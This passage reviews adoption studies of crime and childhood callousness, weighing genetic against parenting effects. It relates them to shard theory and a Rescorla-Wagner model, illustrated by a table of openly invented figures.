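Adoption separates genes from upbringing more thoroughly, because adoptive parents usually aren't related to the child. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* describes a study of 18,070 adoptees in which both genes and upbringing mattered for crime. Criminal behavior in the biological family raised the odds of a conviction by a factor of 1.5, and criminal behavior in the adoptive family raised them by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. Crime is a poor measure of care, but the result shows that a family can affect a child who doesn't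 share its genes.

*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* reviews two studies of callousness in 561 adopted children. Fearless birth mothers tended to have children who were fearless at 18 months and callous at 27 months, even though other people were raising them. Birth mothers who were less affectionate and sociable also tended to have children who were more callous, but the children's own sociability at 18 months did not account for this link.

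That fits poorly with the idea that callous children inherit a weak social reward, because a weak reward should have made them less sociable first. The fearless children fit the theory better, since they could have inherited a weaker penalty instead. But Pope and Turner said little about penalties, and Broussard and colleagues found no link between early fear and later callousness. These results also don't fully separate the effects of genes from those of the womb, since a birth mother provides both. *Examination of promotive and protective effects on early adolescent prosocial behavior* notes that a mother's stress may affect her child before birth.

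Very positive parenting by adoptive mothers also reduced the risk that a fearless child would become callous. In the other study, by Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016), birth mothers' antisocial behavior predicted callousness in the children. Toddlers were less callous when their adoptive mothers gave more positive reinforcement, such as praise and affection, which also weakened the effect of the inherited risk. This is some of the best evidence for shard theory in this field, because the adults who gave the rewards were not the children's genetic parents. But a difficult toddler may get less praise because she is difficult, so the praise may not be the cause of the difference.

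If praise does offset inherited risk, that is a clue to what the children inherit. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a child could inherit a weaker reward (a smaller λ) or slower learning from a normal one (a smaller α). The table uses invented figures to show how much weight a kind thought would gain from 10 or 40 smiles.

| Child | After 10 smiles | After 40 smiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (λ = 1, α = 0.1) | 0.65 | 0.99 |
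| Learns slowly (λ = 1, α = 0.03) | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Has a weaker reward (λ = 0.5, α = 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.49 |

In this simple model, extra smiles help the slow learner catch up, but the child who finds smiles less rewarding falls further behind. Hyde's result looks more like the first case, so the children at risk would have inherited slower learning from other people's reactions rather than less enjoyment of them. However, the inherited risk in his study was a birth mother's antisocial behavior, and nobody measured how strongly the babies responded to a smile.
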